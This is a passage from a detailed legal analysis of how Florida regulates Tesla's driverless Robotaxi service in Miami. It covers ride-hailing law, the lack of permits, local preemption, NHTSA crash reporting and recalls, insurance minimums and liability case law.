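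Ownership is another difficulty. Under section 627.748(1)(e), a TNC "is not deemed to own, control, operate, direct, or manage" the vehicles or drivers on its app, unless a written contract provides for it. That fits Uber's usual business, in which drivers use their own cars. Tesla's *Terms of Use* state that "Tesla owns the Robotaxi and the Robotaxi app". This sentence is good evidence that Tesla runs a company fleet. It comes from a paragraph about intellectual property, however, so it does not prove who holds legal title to each car in Miami.

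The TNC law's history supports an argument that it excludes company fleets. The original act, the Florida Legislature's *Chapter 2017-12* (2017), kept limousines and other for-hire vehicles out of the definition of a TNC vehicle. The Legislature later removed that exclusion and added a sentence allowing one kind of company-owned car, those that comply with the Americans with Disabilities Act and carry people with disabilities. The Legislature would have had little need for that sentence if every company-owned car already qualified.

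The argument is weaker than it looks because the ownership clause only stops anyone from treating a company as the owner merely because it runs the app. The clause does not forbid a company to own cars or change who owns them if it does. Subsection (18) limits a TNC's liability for crashes unless the TNC owns the vehicle, so the Legislature expected that some TNCs would own vehicles.

Section 316.85(4) probably makes it unnecessary to decide whether a driverless service is a TNC. It requires an on-demand autonomous vehicle network to follow the laws that govern TNCs, without declaring the network to be one, and a company can follow those laws without meeting the definition. Applying the subsection only to networks that meet the definition would defeat its purpose, because a service with no human drivers could never connect a rider to one. The Florida Senate's analysis supports this reading,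 describing the networks as subject to the same requirements as TNCs, except those that reasonably apply only to a human driver.

It is unclear whether Tesla also receives the benefits of being a TNC, because the wording of the law supports either reading. Under subsection (2), a TNC is not a common carrier and does not provide taxicab service. Common carriers, such as bus companies, generally owe their passengers a higher standard of care than other businesses do, so the label could matter to an injured rider. Tesla could argue that because it bears the burdens of the TNC law, it should also have its protections. The rider could answer that section 316.85(4) covers laws on how TNCs operate, while subsection (2) concerns what a TNC is, and that Tesla is not one.

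### One ride from request to receipt

Suppose a rider in West Miami takes a Robotaxi to the Fontainebleau area in July 2026. The steps below come mainly from Tesla's support page, *Robotaxi*.

1. **Request.** The rider enters a destination inside the service area, and the app shows an estimated fare and a waiting time. Subsection (4) requires Tesla to disclose either the fare or the method of calculating it before the ride begins. An estimate is not a full substitute, but the flat rate that Tesla published at the launch probably met the requirement.
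2. **Confirmation.** The rider confirms, and the app sends a notice that the car is on its way. For a TNC, a prearranged ride begins when the driver accepts the request. The closest equivalent here is the moment when Tesla's system assigns a car, so the ride probably begins before the rider gets in. Tesla shows the estimate early enough to satisfy either reading.
3. **Pick-up.** The rider checks that the car's licence plate matches the one in the app, which subsection (5) requires Tesla to display before the rider gets in. There is no driver's photograph to show. The car waits for seven minutes, after which Tesla may cancel the ride.
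4. **Journey.** The rider fastens a seat belt and taps "Start Ride". Section 627.748 does not restrict the route, and Refresh Miami reported that Tesla's cars were using highways within the Miami zone. The insurance must be in force throughout.
5. **Receipt.** The prearranged ride ends when the last rider gets out. Within a reasonable time, Tesla must send a receipt with the origin and destination, the total time and distance, and the total fare. According to Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice*, the company collects the pick-up and drop-off points, the date and time, and the distance travelled, and uses these details to generate receipts.
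6. **Records.** Tesla must keep the record of the ride for at least a year. For a ride on 3 July 2026, that means until at least 3 July 2027.

The fare on the receipt may differ from the estimate. Tesla's terms allow the company to add tolls, airport fees and similar costs, and to charge for damage or litter. Subsection (4) does not cap the final fare at the estimate.

Tesla's privacy notice gives no fixed period for keeping records. Tesla states that it keeps personal data for the shortest period possible, or as long as the law requires. Florida's one-year rule is therefore consistent with the notice, and Tesla would have to keep the ride record for that year even if the rider asked it to delete the data sooner.

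Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) gives the same sequence of fare estimate, confirmation and licence plate check for the Cybercab. These ride-hailing duties apply whether or not the car has a steering wheel.

Tesla's Robotaxi terms do not mention Florida. The March 2026 version, which predates the Miami launch, gives California consumers the address of a state complaints office but offers nothing similar for other states. Tesla can change the terms by posting a new version. Several of the general rules still affect Florida riders. The person who books must be at least 18 and must travel in the car, so a Miami resident cannot send a Robotaxi to collect an elderly parent. The definition of a rider in section 627.748 allows someone to request a ride for another person, but it probably does not require a company to offer that option.

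Section 627.748 sets no fine if Tesla fails to send a receipt or charges a fare that it did not disclose. Under the terms, a rider must first write to Tesla about the dispute, and after 60 days may take it to an arbitrator in the rider's own city or county. The rider can use small claims court instead, and can opt out of arbitration by letter within 30 days of accepting the terms.

Tesla appears to have a nondiscrimination policy for the driverless service, as subsection (14)(a) requires. Tesla did not list one among the rider policies in its March terms, though it described that list as incomplete. By August, its support page included a "Non-Discrimination Policy" for Robotaxi.

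### The accountant's report every two years

Section 627.748 has one regular check on companies. Every two years, a TNC must pay for an independent certified public accountant's report on whether it complied with the law and send it to the Department of Financial Services. The first reports were due by 1 January 2019, so the next are due by 1 January 2027. A company that has operated for less than two years reports on the time since it started. If the duty applies to Tesla, its first report would cover slightly less than six months.

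The report's "sole purpose" under subsection (12)(e) is to verify compliance with subsections (8) and (12). Subsection (12) covers driver screening. Subsection (8) covers what the company must tell its drivers about insurance, when insurers may exclude coverage, and the log-on times the company must provide after a crash. The accountant does not examine fares, receipts, ride records or the nondiscrimination policy, even at a company with human drivers.

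A fleet with no drivers leaves very little to examine, because it has no driver applications, background checks or written notices to drivers. The log-on times may be the only substantial item, if that duty still applies. Tesla could also argue that the report reasonably applies only to human drivers, since its purpose is to check how a company screens and treats them.

The Florida Senate's analysis counts against that last step, because it lists the reports among the duties that driverless networks would have. But it does not explain what the accountant would examine, and it was written for the Senate's version of the bill, while the Legislature enacted the House version. Still, the duty to file falls on the company, not on a driver, so the safer reading is that Tesla must file a report even if it is nearly empty. This is an inference from the statute's wording, and a rule or statement from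 the department could settle the question.

The penalties are small for a company of Tesla's size. If the accountant finds that a TNC broke subsection (8) or (12), the department must fine it $10,000, and the company must file another report by the following January. The fine for a second adverse finding is $20,000. The statute also sets a $10,000 fine for filing late, but as worded it applies to reports required under paragraph (f), which covers the follow-up report, while the regular report comes under paragraph (e). If Tesla did not file its first report, the department's clearest remedy would be to ask a court to order it to do so.

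## Permits and oversight of driverless service in Florida

Tesla did not need a permit from any state or local agency to carry passengers in Miami with nobody at the wheel. Florida law sets conditions that each car must meet and largely leaves the company to judge whether its cars meet them. Once the cars are on the road, local police and NHTSA do most of the checking.

### No permit to apply for

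Florida has no permit requirement for Robotaxi in section 316.85, on autonomous vehicles, or section 627.748, on ride-hailing, the two sections where one would most likely appear. In the Florida Senate's text, section 316.85 allows a fully autonomous vehicle to operate in the state without requiring an application. A company does not have to submit a test record or a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

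The ride-hailing law also lets a company start carrying passengers without an operating licence or anyone's approval. It requires a transportation network company (TNC) to keep an agent in Florida and file an accountant's report every two years. A company has to notify the state in writing only if it chooses to be a "luxury ground" TNC, which connects riders to limousines and similar for-hire cars.

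Outside accounts agree with this reading. Fisher Phillips concluded in 2018, before the current law, that Florida required no additional permit, licence or approval from any state or local body to operate an autonomous vehicle. In December 2024 the Miami Herald's *Waymo says it's bringing its fully driverless robotaxis to Miami* reported that self-driving cars "require no specific permits to operate in Florida". When Waymo opened to the public thirteen months later, the Herald's *Want to ride in a driverless vehicle?* (2026) described its service as "not subject to routine regulation by any government agency". Both articles were about Waymo, but the same statutes apply to Tesla.

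Tesla does not appear to have announced any formal notice to a Florida agency before the July launch, and neither statute required one. The Florida Department of Transportation does not license robotaxis, but it and Tesla's Cybercab team were both among the announced speakers at a November industry conference in Orlando, according to WFTV's *Florida Automated Vehicles Summit explores autonomy at scale in Orlando* (2026).

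Florida also does not require a company to carry passengers with a safety monitor before offering rides without one. Miami was the first city where Tesla launched its service without monitors, according to The Next Web's *Tesla brings its Robotaxi to Miami, and drops the safety monitor*. Waymo planned a slower start there, first with technicians in the driver's seat, then with driverless rides for employees, and finally with public service.

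Nevada requires a permit for commercial driverless service. In June 2026 Tesla asked the state's transportation authority for permits for 5,000 autonomous vehicles in Las Vegas, and the authority set a maximum of ten (Fortune, 2026). The permit confined the cars to an approved corridor along the Strip, barred speeds above 45 miles per hour and required every car to carry the word "Robotaxi". The commissioners approved Tesla's application on 20 August, along with those of Waymo and Aviari Services (Nevada Transportation Authority, 2026). Texas now also requires an authorisation for commercial driverless service (Texas DMV, *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*). Florida officials had no application on which to impose a fleet cap or a speed limit.

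### Conditions on the car

Section 319.145 comes closest to a substitute for a permit. The text in the Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles* (2023) dates from the 2019 act, and House Bill 1469 reprinted the same wording in 2026 as the law it proposed to amend. It sets three main conditions for a fully autonomous vehicle:

- **Federal certification.** Where federal law requires it, the manufacturer must have certified the car to the federal safety standards. The car must carry the certification label, including a reference to any federal exemption.
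- **Ability to obey traffic law.** The car must be "capable of being operated in compliance" with Florida's traffic and motor vehicle laws, whether or not its automated driving system is engaged.
- **Minimal risk condition.** The car must be able to reach a reasonably safe state if its driving system fails and can no longer perform the entire driving task.

A Model Y meets the certification condition like any other new car, and a person can lawfully drive it from the front-left seat when the system is off. Those conditions are harder to apply to the Cybercab, which has no controls for a human driver.

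The traffic-law condition concerns whether the car is able to obey traffic law, so one illegal turn would not show that a Robotaxi fails it, but a pattern of violations might. For example, if every car in the fleet drove past stopped school buses, a challenger could argue that the system could not operate lawfully on roads where school buses stop.

Section 319.145 requires the car to be able to reach a minimal risk condition, such as a safe stop, when "a failure of the automated driving system occurs" that leaves the system unable to drive within its intended operational design domain. If a storm floods a street so deeply that the street falls outside that domain, the system has met conditions that Tesla did not design it for, which is different from a failure. Read literally, the section does not require the car to be able to stop safely in that case, although a sensible engineer would design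 it to do so and a court might read "failure" more broadly.

Under subsection (4), NHTSA's regulations prevail over the section where the two conflict. The section does not assign anyone to test whether a car meets its conditions, and it contains no penalty of its own.

In practice, the state routinely deals with each car only at registration. Until July 2024, owners' documents for autonomous vehicles went by post to the headquarters of the Florida Department of Highway Safety and Motor Vehicles (FLHSMV). The department then let county tax collector offices and licence plate agencies process the transactions, according to FLHSMV's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). The clerk takes an application for title, checks proof of insurance at the levels Florida sets for autonomous vehicles, enters the vehicle identification number and adds an "AV" brand to the title record. None of these steps requires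 a driving test or evidence that the car can reach a minimal risk condition.

The state may not be able to count robotaxis reliably from the brand. The department instructs clerks to enter details that match the manufacturer's certificate of origin or an existing title, and Tesla also sells the Model Y to people who drive it themselves. A clerk would probably know that a particular Model Y was an autonomous vehicle only if Tesla declared it as one.

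### Cars with plates from another state

The first subsection of section 319.145 sets certification and traffic-law conditions for an autonomous vehicle "registered in this state". On a literal reading, those conditions do not apply to a Model Y with Texas plates. The subsection on minimal risk conditions does not repeat that phrase, but it refers to "the autonomous vehicle", which most naturally means the Florida-registered vehicle already described.

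Other laws fill most of this gap. Federal certification rules apply to new vehicles nationwide, and Florida's traffic laws apply to visiting cars. The insurance rules for on-demand networks cover any fully autonomous vehicle that is logged on with its system engaged, regardless of its plates. However, a Texas-plated robotaxi might not be subject to Florida's requirement that it be able to reach a minimal risk condition.

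Section 316.85(5) may restore even that requirement for some cars. It provides that a vehicle operating with its teleoperation system engaged "must meet the requirements of s. 319.145", without mentioning where the vehicle is registered. A company could argue that those requirements apply only to Florida-registered vehicles, so a car registered in Texas has none to meet. A court would have good reason to reject that argument because it would leave the provision with no effect on cars registered outside Florida. The subsection would still apply only while teleoperation is engaged.

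The question may be short-lived for a fleet that stays in Miami, because Florida's registration law, in chapter 320, separately determines when a vehicle kept in the state needs Florida plates. The Cybercabs waiting beside the airport in July already had them. The question is more likely to arise for cars that a company brings in from another state for a few days, such as for a large event.

### Cities, the county and the airport

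Florida bars local regulation through two clauses. Section 316.85(6) bans local taxes, fees, for-hire rules and any "other requirement" for autonomous vehicles. Under section 627.748(17), in the Florida Senate's text, transportation network companies, their drivers and their vehicles are "governed exclusively by state law". That section forbids local bodies, including airport and port authorities, from imposing licences, taxes on prearranged rides or any "rate, entry, operation, or other requirement".

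Tesla can rely on the first clause directly, because its cars are autonomous vehicles. It can rely on the second only if it shares the benefits of transportation network company status, which is unclear. The difference hardly matters on city streets, because "other requirement" is broad enough to stop a city from requiring a permit, capping the number of cars, closing listed streets to them or requiring Tesla to hand over data.

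Other places are considering rules that Miami could not adopt. A bill before the Washington, D.C., council would cap the number of robotaxis and charge operators a tax of 15 cents per mile, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026). A New Jersey bill would require at least two kinds of sensor besides cameras, which would exclude Tesla's camera-only cars. Florida's Legislature could pass a law like New Jersey's, but Miami-Dade County could not.

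The county can regulate delivery robots, but it has no power to write safety rules for driverless cars. County attorney Bonzon-Keenan's *Ordinance relating to the operation of personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (2026) would set detailed safety rules for the robots, with civil penalties for violations. It was on the county commission's agenda on 21 July 2026, less than three weeks after Tesla's launch.

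Both preemption clauses make an exception for airports and seaports. Section 316.85(6) lets an airport charge reasonable fees consistent with what it charges companies that provide similar services, while the TNC clause permits reasonable pick-up fees consistent with those that taxi companies pay. Under both clauses, the airport may decide where cars wait and pick up passengers.

Neither exception expressly allows an airport to refuse robotaxis altogether. A ban would seem to be one of the forbidden "other requirements", though the airport could argue that it was only managing its own property. An airport can keep robotaxis away from its terminals without a ban if it has not yet assigned a pick-up place. The airport's position is clearer in Nevada, where Tesla's permit prohibits pick-ups within a quarter of a mile of the airport unless the airport operator authorises them.

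Miami-Dade County owns Miami International Airport, so it has more influence at the terminal kerb than on the streets outside. When Waymo opened its Miami service in January, it announced plans to reach the airport "soon" (Waymo, 2026). The Miami Herald (2026) reported that airport rides were still unavailable after reporters tested the service in late February. Tesla had the airport inside its zone by December but did not yet serve the terminals. Neither company appears to have explained the delay, which could be due to talks over fees and kerb space or to the companies' own plans.

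Local leaders mostly welcomed driverless service. In Waymo's 2024 announcement, Francis Suarez, then mayor of Miami, called the technology "a safe and convenient option." The Miami Herald noted that he had no way to support the claim, because the city doesn't regulate the companies or have access to their safety data. Waymo's 2026 launch announcement also included a statement from Anthony Rodriguez, who chairs the county commission. City and county officials do not appear to have made comparable statements about Tesla.

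A city can still prepare its own staff and residents. In an editorial about Waymo, *The future arrived quietly. Coral Gables should meet it prepared*, the Coral Gables Gazette accepted that the city could not require a permit or restrict where the cars went. It urged the city to confirm that police and fire crews had trained with the vehicles, to tell residents what to do when one blocks a lane, and to ask Waymo for a public briefing, which the company could decline.

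Tesla offers similar help voluntarily. In *First Responder Information for Robotaxi*, it provides emergency guides for the Model Y and invites crews to request training in person or online. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025) lists a 24-hour telephone line and explains how to immobilise a car, reach the people inside and tow it. Tesla has published an appendix to that plan for Arizona but lists none for Florida, where neither section 316.85 nor section 319.145 requires such a plan. Basenor, a blog run by a seller of Tesla accessories, reported in *Tesla Robotaxi Launches in Miami* (2026) that Coral Gables fire crews had completed emergency training. The blog is weak evidence, but such training is common before a launch. In February, Waymo showed its car to Tampa's fire and police departments before starting service there, Tampa Bay 28 reported.

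### Police and federal crash reports

Florida police can stop a driverless car, clear it from the road and investigate a crash, although the law is unclear about who should receive a traffic ticket. These powers apply to individual cars, and no provision in the autonomous-vehicle statutes allows a police chief to suspend a fleet.

The most regular source of safety information is a federal crash-reporting order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years from its issue that April. It binds only the manufacturers and operators that NHTSA has served with it, including Tesla, which has filed reports on its Austin robotaxis.

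A company must report a crash on a public road if its automated driving system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. The deadline depends on the outcome of the crash and is counted from when the company receives notice of it from any source, including a news report or a customer complaint.

| Crash or event involving a robotaxi | Report to NHTSA |
|---|---|
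| Someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment | Within five days |
| A vehicle in the crash hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Within five days |
| An air bag deploys, or any vehicle needs a tow | Within five days |
| Only property damage, expected to exceed $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month |
| The robotaxi hits a post or parked car, with damage of $1,000 or less | By the 15th of the next month |
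| Another vehicle hits the stationary robotaxi, with damage of $1,000 or less and none of the serious outcomes above | None |
| A near miss, or an unexplained stop with no collision | None |

The order treats a robotaxi as involved in a crash even if it touches nothing, such as when its sudden braking contributes to a collision between two other cars. A company that fails to report fully or truthfully risks civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

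News coverage does not appear to have reported a Tesla Robotaxi crash in Florida by early December 2026. The launch-weekend drives through floodwater and the long wait behind a piece of bark were not crashes as the order defines them, so Tesla did not have to report them. NHTSA can still learn of such events from complaints and press coverage.

A June 2026 crash in Miami shows how this oversight works. A Waymo Jaguar with nobody at the wheel was going straight in clear weather when it and a pickup truck collided, according to a copy of the company's report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026). Waymo reported no injuries, but the Jaguar had to be towed, which is enough to require a report within five days. The Miami Police Department investigated the crash, and NHTSA received Waymo's report and could request more information. No state agency had a permit to review, and the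 city could not have required Waymo to change anything before sending out another car.

Crash reports depend largely on what the company writes. Tesla first reported "property damage only" from a July 2025 collision in which a robotaxi turning right at 2 miles per hour hit an SUV. It later amended the report to add that someone had gone to hospital, according to Fortune (2026), citing Electrek. The order requires such updates, so the amendment is partly evidence that the rule works, but it also shows that the first public report of a crash can understate the harm.

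The public may also see less than NHTSA does. A company can ask the agency to keep three items confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. For a car that crashed in floodwater, the last two would be the most informative parts of the report. In its Miami report, Waymo disclosed that the car was within its operational design domain.

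Remote driving creates another possible gap. Suppose a Tesla employee remotely takes over a stranded car, the automated system disengages, and the employee hits a parked van a minute later. Read literally, the order does not require a report, because the system was not engaged in the 30 seconds before the crash. A regulator studying driverless service would want to know about a crash caused by a remote driver.

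NHTSA defended these limits in a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The agency had received fourteen comments and kept the order in its current form. It argued that minor collisions seldom give it information it can act on, and that reports of near misses would increase the burden on industry. Consumer Reports called mandatory reporting "essential to the agency's safety mandate" in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. It had criticised the current version of the order when the government announced it in 2025, for dropping some earlier requirements and doing little about companies that under-report. NHTSA now plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would let both sides argue over its scope again.

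By mid-May 2026, Tesla had reported 17 robotaxi incidents, all in Austin, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). In one, a pickup truck drove into a Model Y stopped at a stop sign. This count is a poor measure of safety because it includes crashes that other drivers caused and gives no mileage for comparison. NHTSA describes the order that requires these reports as an early-warning tool for finding defects.

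### Investigations and recalls

NHTSA's power over defects and recalls covers driving software because federal law treats an automated driving system as motor vehicle equipment, like brakes or air bags. The agency can demand records during an investigation. A manufacturer must also report a safety defect it discovers itself, even if no crash has triggered the reporting order.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo in May 2024 after the company's cars hit stationary objects that "a competent driver would be expected to avoid", the Miami Herald reported. In 2025, Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars over software that caused collisions with chains, gates and other barriers, according to CBS News. NHTSA also found that faulty software could lead Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses, CBS News reported in *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide*. A recall covers the affected vehicles wherever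 they operate, so a defect first noticed in Texas can lead to a correction in Miami.

NHTSA uses these powers after a problem appears, and they apply to the vehicle and its software. The agency does not decide whether a company may run a taxi service in a particular city. California had that authority in 2023, and it suspended Cruise's operations after one of the General Motors subsidiary's robotaxis dragged an injured pedestrian 20 feet. General Motors later closed the robotaxi business.

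Florida has no permit to suspend. If a robotaxi did the same in Miami, police could investigate, NHTSA could open a defect case and the injured person could sue. A state agency might argue that the cars no longer met section 319.145 and challenge their registration or ask a court to stop them, but neither that section nor section 316.85 sets out a procedure for doing either. The service would probably stop soonest if the company halted it voluntarily under pressure from NHTSA and the public.

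### The dispute over approval in advance

Florida's leaders chose this arrangement deliberately. Governor DeSantis described the 2019 act as removing "unnecessary obstacles that hinder the development of autonomous vehicle technology", according to The Truth About Cars' *Florida Governor Signs Bill Allowing AVs Without Human Safety Drivers* (2019). He signed it at a state test track in Auburndale and invited companies to move from California to Florida. Insurance Journal reported that he told the audience the law would bring "high-paying jobs to the state while making our roads safer". Jason Fischer, the Republican representative who sponsored the bill, valued its "ultimate flexibility for companies".

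Events since then support part of this case. Waymo and Tesla both opened public service in Miami in 2026, and Tesla added Tampa and Orlando within three weeks without seeking new permission. Nevada's permit limited Tesla to ten cars, although the company had asked for 5,000. But the permit requirement did not keep either company out of Nevada, so Florida probably gained faster and larger deployments more than it gained companies that would otherwise have stayed away. Faster deployment also does not show that the promised engineering jobs moved to Florida.

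Companies contend that their cars already drive more safely than people and that delaying them therefore leads to more deaths. As of January 2026, Waymo based its safety claim on 127 million driverless miles. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Miami Herald that the company had "cherry-picked" some of its published data. "Basically you are trusting Waymo to do the right thing," he said. Experts told the newspaper that a few billion miles would be needed to draw reliable conclusions. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted by Fortune (2026) in February, wrote that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver.

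Tesla had much less evidence than Waymo. Its July total of 380,000 miles without a monitor is less than 0.02% of two billion miles. That is enough to reveal a system that crashes constantly, but not enough to show a lower death rate than human drivers have.

Requiring approval in advance can be useful even if the agency does not know a driverless system's death rate. The agency can start by allowing ten cars on one street, require data before allowing more, and withdraw permission after a bad crash. Supporters of Florida's law can argue that a permit might give the public false confidence, because if measuring the death rate takes billions of miles, a state official could not determine it from an application. Henry Liu, who runs autonomous-vehicle testing facilities at the University of Michigan, wants federal guidelines and a test comparable to the one human drivers take. Such a test would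 not prove that a system was safer than people, but it could catch basic failures before the public encountered them.

In 2024, Liu thought Waymo's service was probably safe enough to use because it was small and kept to slower surface streets, but he warned that highway driving would be a more serious challenge. His assessment does not easily apply to Tesla's service in Miami, where the cars were using highways at launch.

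Koopman raised a different objection, about people who never chose to ride. He thought a passenger would probably be fine. "The right question is, should you walk in front of one?" he said, adding that he does not. Unlike a rider, who can weigh the risk and decline, a pedestrian in West Miami has to share the street with the cars. This is the best argument for some public decision before a launch, because Florida's law gives neither the pedestrian nor the city council a say.

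The Coral Gables editorial objected to giving driverless cars a "civic free pass", though it did not oppose the cars themselves. It cited a Waymo that stopped on the Venetian Causeway during an evening commute in January, forcing drivers to go around it into oncoming lanes. A reader replied that a city with so many terrible crashes should welcome technology that reduces traffic deaths.

Two bills in the 2026 session, from Representative Angie Nixon and Senator Tracie Davis, would have changed current law by requiring a person in the vehicle for certain kinds of work. Neither would have created a permit or required any agency to examine the driving system.

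Nixon's House Bill 1469 had the wider scope. It would have banned carrying passengers or goods for hire without a licensed human on board, and the ban would also have covered any autonomous vehicle that engaged in "interstate commerce" (Florida House of Representatives, *HB 1469*, 2026). The ban was not limited to vehicles registered in Florida, so Texas plates would not have exempted a car. It would have ended driverless service by both Waymo and Tesla, but an owner's private trips within the state would probably have remained legal. The bill died in the House's Government Operations Subcommittee.

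Davis's bill would have required a licensed human in autonomous vehicles that delivered commercial goods directly to a home or business, so it would not have affected Robotaxi's passengers (Florida Senate, *SB 1258*, 2026). It would also have directed FLHSMV to report to the Legislature on how certain autonomous-vehicle technology affects public safety and transportation jobs.

Supporters of the 2019 law could object that a human on board removes much of the economic reason for a driverless service, and that a bored monitor may react too late to prevent a crash. Supporters of Davis's bill could answer that a monitor can at least move a stalled car off a causeway or help an injured person, and that drivers' jobs are a legitimate public concern. The report the bill called for would have given legislators some Florida evidence on safety and employment. The bill went to three Senate committees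 in January and died in the first, Transportation, on 13 March, with no recorded committee vote.

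## Insurance and liability when a driverless car crashes

Because Florida does not examine a driverless service before it starts, the public depends heavily on insurance and the right to sue after a crash. Traffic law treats the car's engaged automated driving system as its operator. Insurance law sets the required coverage, and tort law determines who owes damages to an injured person.

Liability insurance pays only when someone it covers is liable, so a cyclist hit by a robotaxi with a $1 million policy must still show that an insured party owes damages.

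### The insurance a robotaxi must carry

Section 627.749 of the Florida Statutes sets insurance requirements for a fully autonomous vehicle when its driving system is engaged and it is logged on to a network or on a prearranged ride. The car must have at least $1 million in primary liability coverage for death, injury and property damage combined. It must also have personal injury protection, Florida's no-fault coverage, and uninsured-motorist coverage, which pays when the driver at fault has too little insurance or none. The car's owner, the network company or both may buy the insurance.

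The liability minimum for human ride-hailing drivers depends on whether they have accepted a ride. The table compares the minimums in section 627.749 with those for human drivers in the Florida Senate's text of section 627.748(7).

| Stage | Human driver | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Logged on, waiting for a request | $50,000 per person injured, $100,000 per incident, $25,000 for property | $1 million |
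| On the way to a pickup | $1 million | $1 million |
| Carrying a rider | $1 million | $1 million |

The difference during waiting time matters because a robotaxi can spend hours driving empty between trips. The exact start of a driverless ride also doesn't matter for insurance, since being logged on is enough.

In early 2026 Lyft asked legislators to lower the insurance minimum for human drivers on the way to a pickup, the Miami Herald reported. DiCeglie's *SB 632* (2026) would have reduced it to the amounts for waiting drivers but left section 627.749 unchanged. An empty robotaxi on the way to a pickup would then have needed 20 times as much cover for one injured person as an Uber driver making the same trip. The bill died in a Senate committee on 13 March, according to the Florida Senate's *SB 632* (2026) record, and an identical House bill, *HB 585* (2026), died the same day. The robotaxi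 minimum also appears unchanged, since *Personal Injury Claims Involving Autonomous Vehicles in Florida* (Smatko, 2026), a lawyer's note dated about two weeks before Tesla's launch, listed the same three kinds of cover.

The requirements of section 627.749 apply only while the automated driving system is engaged. Read literally, the $1 million minimum no longer applies if a Tesla employee remotely moves a stranded car and the system disengages, and lower minimums elsewhere in Florida law apply instead. A fleet owner would probably buy a policy that covers the car whether or not the system is engaged, but the section does not require one.

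The section also has no rule for a lapsed policy. If a human driver's insurance lapses, the network company's policy must cover the claim from the first dollar, but that rule refers to the "TNC driver's insurance" and so may not apply to driverless cars. Tesla appears to own its fleet as well as run the network, so any lapse would be its own fault. The gap would matter more if one company owned the cars and another ran the app.

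### No-fault cover

Personal injury protection pays part of an injured person's medical bills and lost income regardless of who caused the crash. Drivers must carry at least $10,000 of it, according to Beckman, a Florida injury lawyer. That amount helps after a minor injury but soon runs out after a serious one.

Florida's no-fault law was still in force when Tesla began carrying passengers in Miami. Some law firms and insurance agencies published pages in 2026 suggesting that the state had repealed it or was about to, and Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, corrected them. The Legislature has passed a repeal only once, in 2021, and Governor DeSantis vetoed it. The two repeal bills of the 2026 session died in committee on 13 March (LegiScan, *FL S0522*, 2026; *FL H0769*, 2026).

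### What the operator rule settles in a civil suit

The Florida Senate's text of section 316.85(3) applies the operator rule "for purposes of this chapter", which covers traffic rules, not damages. Nobody can sue software, so an injured cyclist cannot obtain compensation through this rule alone.

Chapter 324 of the Florida Statutes, which covers drivers' and owners' financial responsibility for crashes, has its own definition of "operator." Section 324.021, *Definitions; minimum insurance required* (2024), defines the term as a "person who is in actual physical control" of a vehicle. An empty robotaxi can therefore have an operator under the traffic chapter but not under chapter 324.

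The rule still has some indirect effect on liability. Because the system is the operator, it must stop at red lights and yield like any driver, and Florida courts generally treat a traffic violation as evidence of negligence. A cyclist's lawyer could use a robotaxi's illegal turn as such evidence, but would still need a defendant who is legally responsible for the turn.

Smatko argues that the rule also bars claims that treat a human occupant as a negligent driver, which shifts attention to the companies behind the system. The conclusion about occupants is sensible, but the statute is hardly necessary to reach it, because ordinary negligence principles also don't treat a passenger who never touches the controls as a driver.

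Before the 2019 act, trial lawyers complained that Florida had no standard for the liability of owners, manufacturers and insurers. *Responsible Autonomous Vehicle Legislation*, by the law firm Swope, Rodante P.A., listed such a standard among five things missing from the law. The firm's founding partner led the state's trial lawyers' association at the time. The 2019 act added the operator rule and the insurance minimums but left the courts to decide who the defendant should be.

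### The limit on ride-hailing companies' liability

Florida law strongly protects companies like Uber and Lyft from lawsuits over their drivers. Under the case law, much of that protection depends on the drivers being independent and using their own cars.

In July 2017 Rolando Cepero, who was carrying a Lyft passenger, collided with a motorcycle ridden by Dexter Franklin. Franklin's guardian, Natasha Abner, settled with Cepero and sued Lyft. She argued that Lyft was responsible for Cepero's driving and had been careless in hiring and keeping him. Florida's Third District Court of Appeal, which covers Miami, ruled for Lyft in October 2025. Judge Logue, in *Natasha Abner, Etc. v. Lyft Florida, Inc., Etc* (2025), reasoned in three steps:

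1. Under section 627.748(9), a ride-hailing driver is an independent contractor if the company does not set the driver's hours, does not forbid work for rival apps or in other jobs, and agrees to the arrangement in writing.
2. Cepero's arrangement with Lyft met those conditions.
3. A company that hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's negligence, because it does not control how the contractor does the work.

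The court did not decide whether a ride-hailing company can ever be liable for careless hiring. Abner's evidence was too weak to raise the issue, consisting mainly of two negative reviews out of hundreds of rides and a reckless-driving citation that had not led to a conviction.

None of the three steps applies to Robotaxi. The car has no contractor who chooses when to work and which apps to use, and Tesla controls how its software drives. Tesla therefore can't rely much on *Abner* if one of its cars hits a motorcyclist.

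The Legislature added a broader protection in 2020, which did not apply to Abner's earlier crash. Under section 627.748(18), a TNC is not liable for harm from the use of a driver's car merely because it runs the app or is affiliated with the driver. To qualify, the company must not have been negligent "under this section" or committed a crime, must have met its statutory duties regarding the driver, and must not be "the owner or bailee" of the car. A bailee is someone who holds another person's property for a particular purpose, such as a valet who parks a guest's car.

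Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal interpreted this protection broadly in *Haddad v. Lyft*, decided on 13 May 2026. Louise Haddad alleged that a Lyft driver had assaulted her and that Lyft had misled her about safety. Rabb (2026) reported in *Florida Court Says 2020 Law Gives ‘Very Broad’ Liability Immunity* that the court called the immunity "very broad" and applied it even to claims about Lyft's own conduct. Ramos (2026) explained in *Haddad v. Lyft Florida, Inc*, a summary for injury lawyers, that the exception for negligence covers only failures to meet the ride-hailing law's own requirements.

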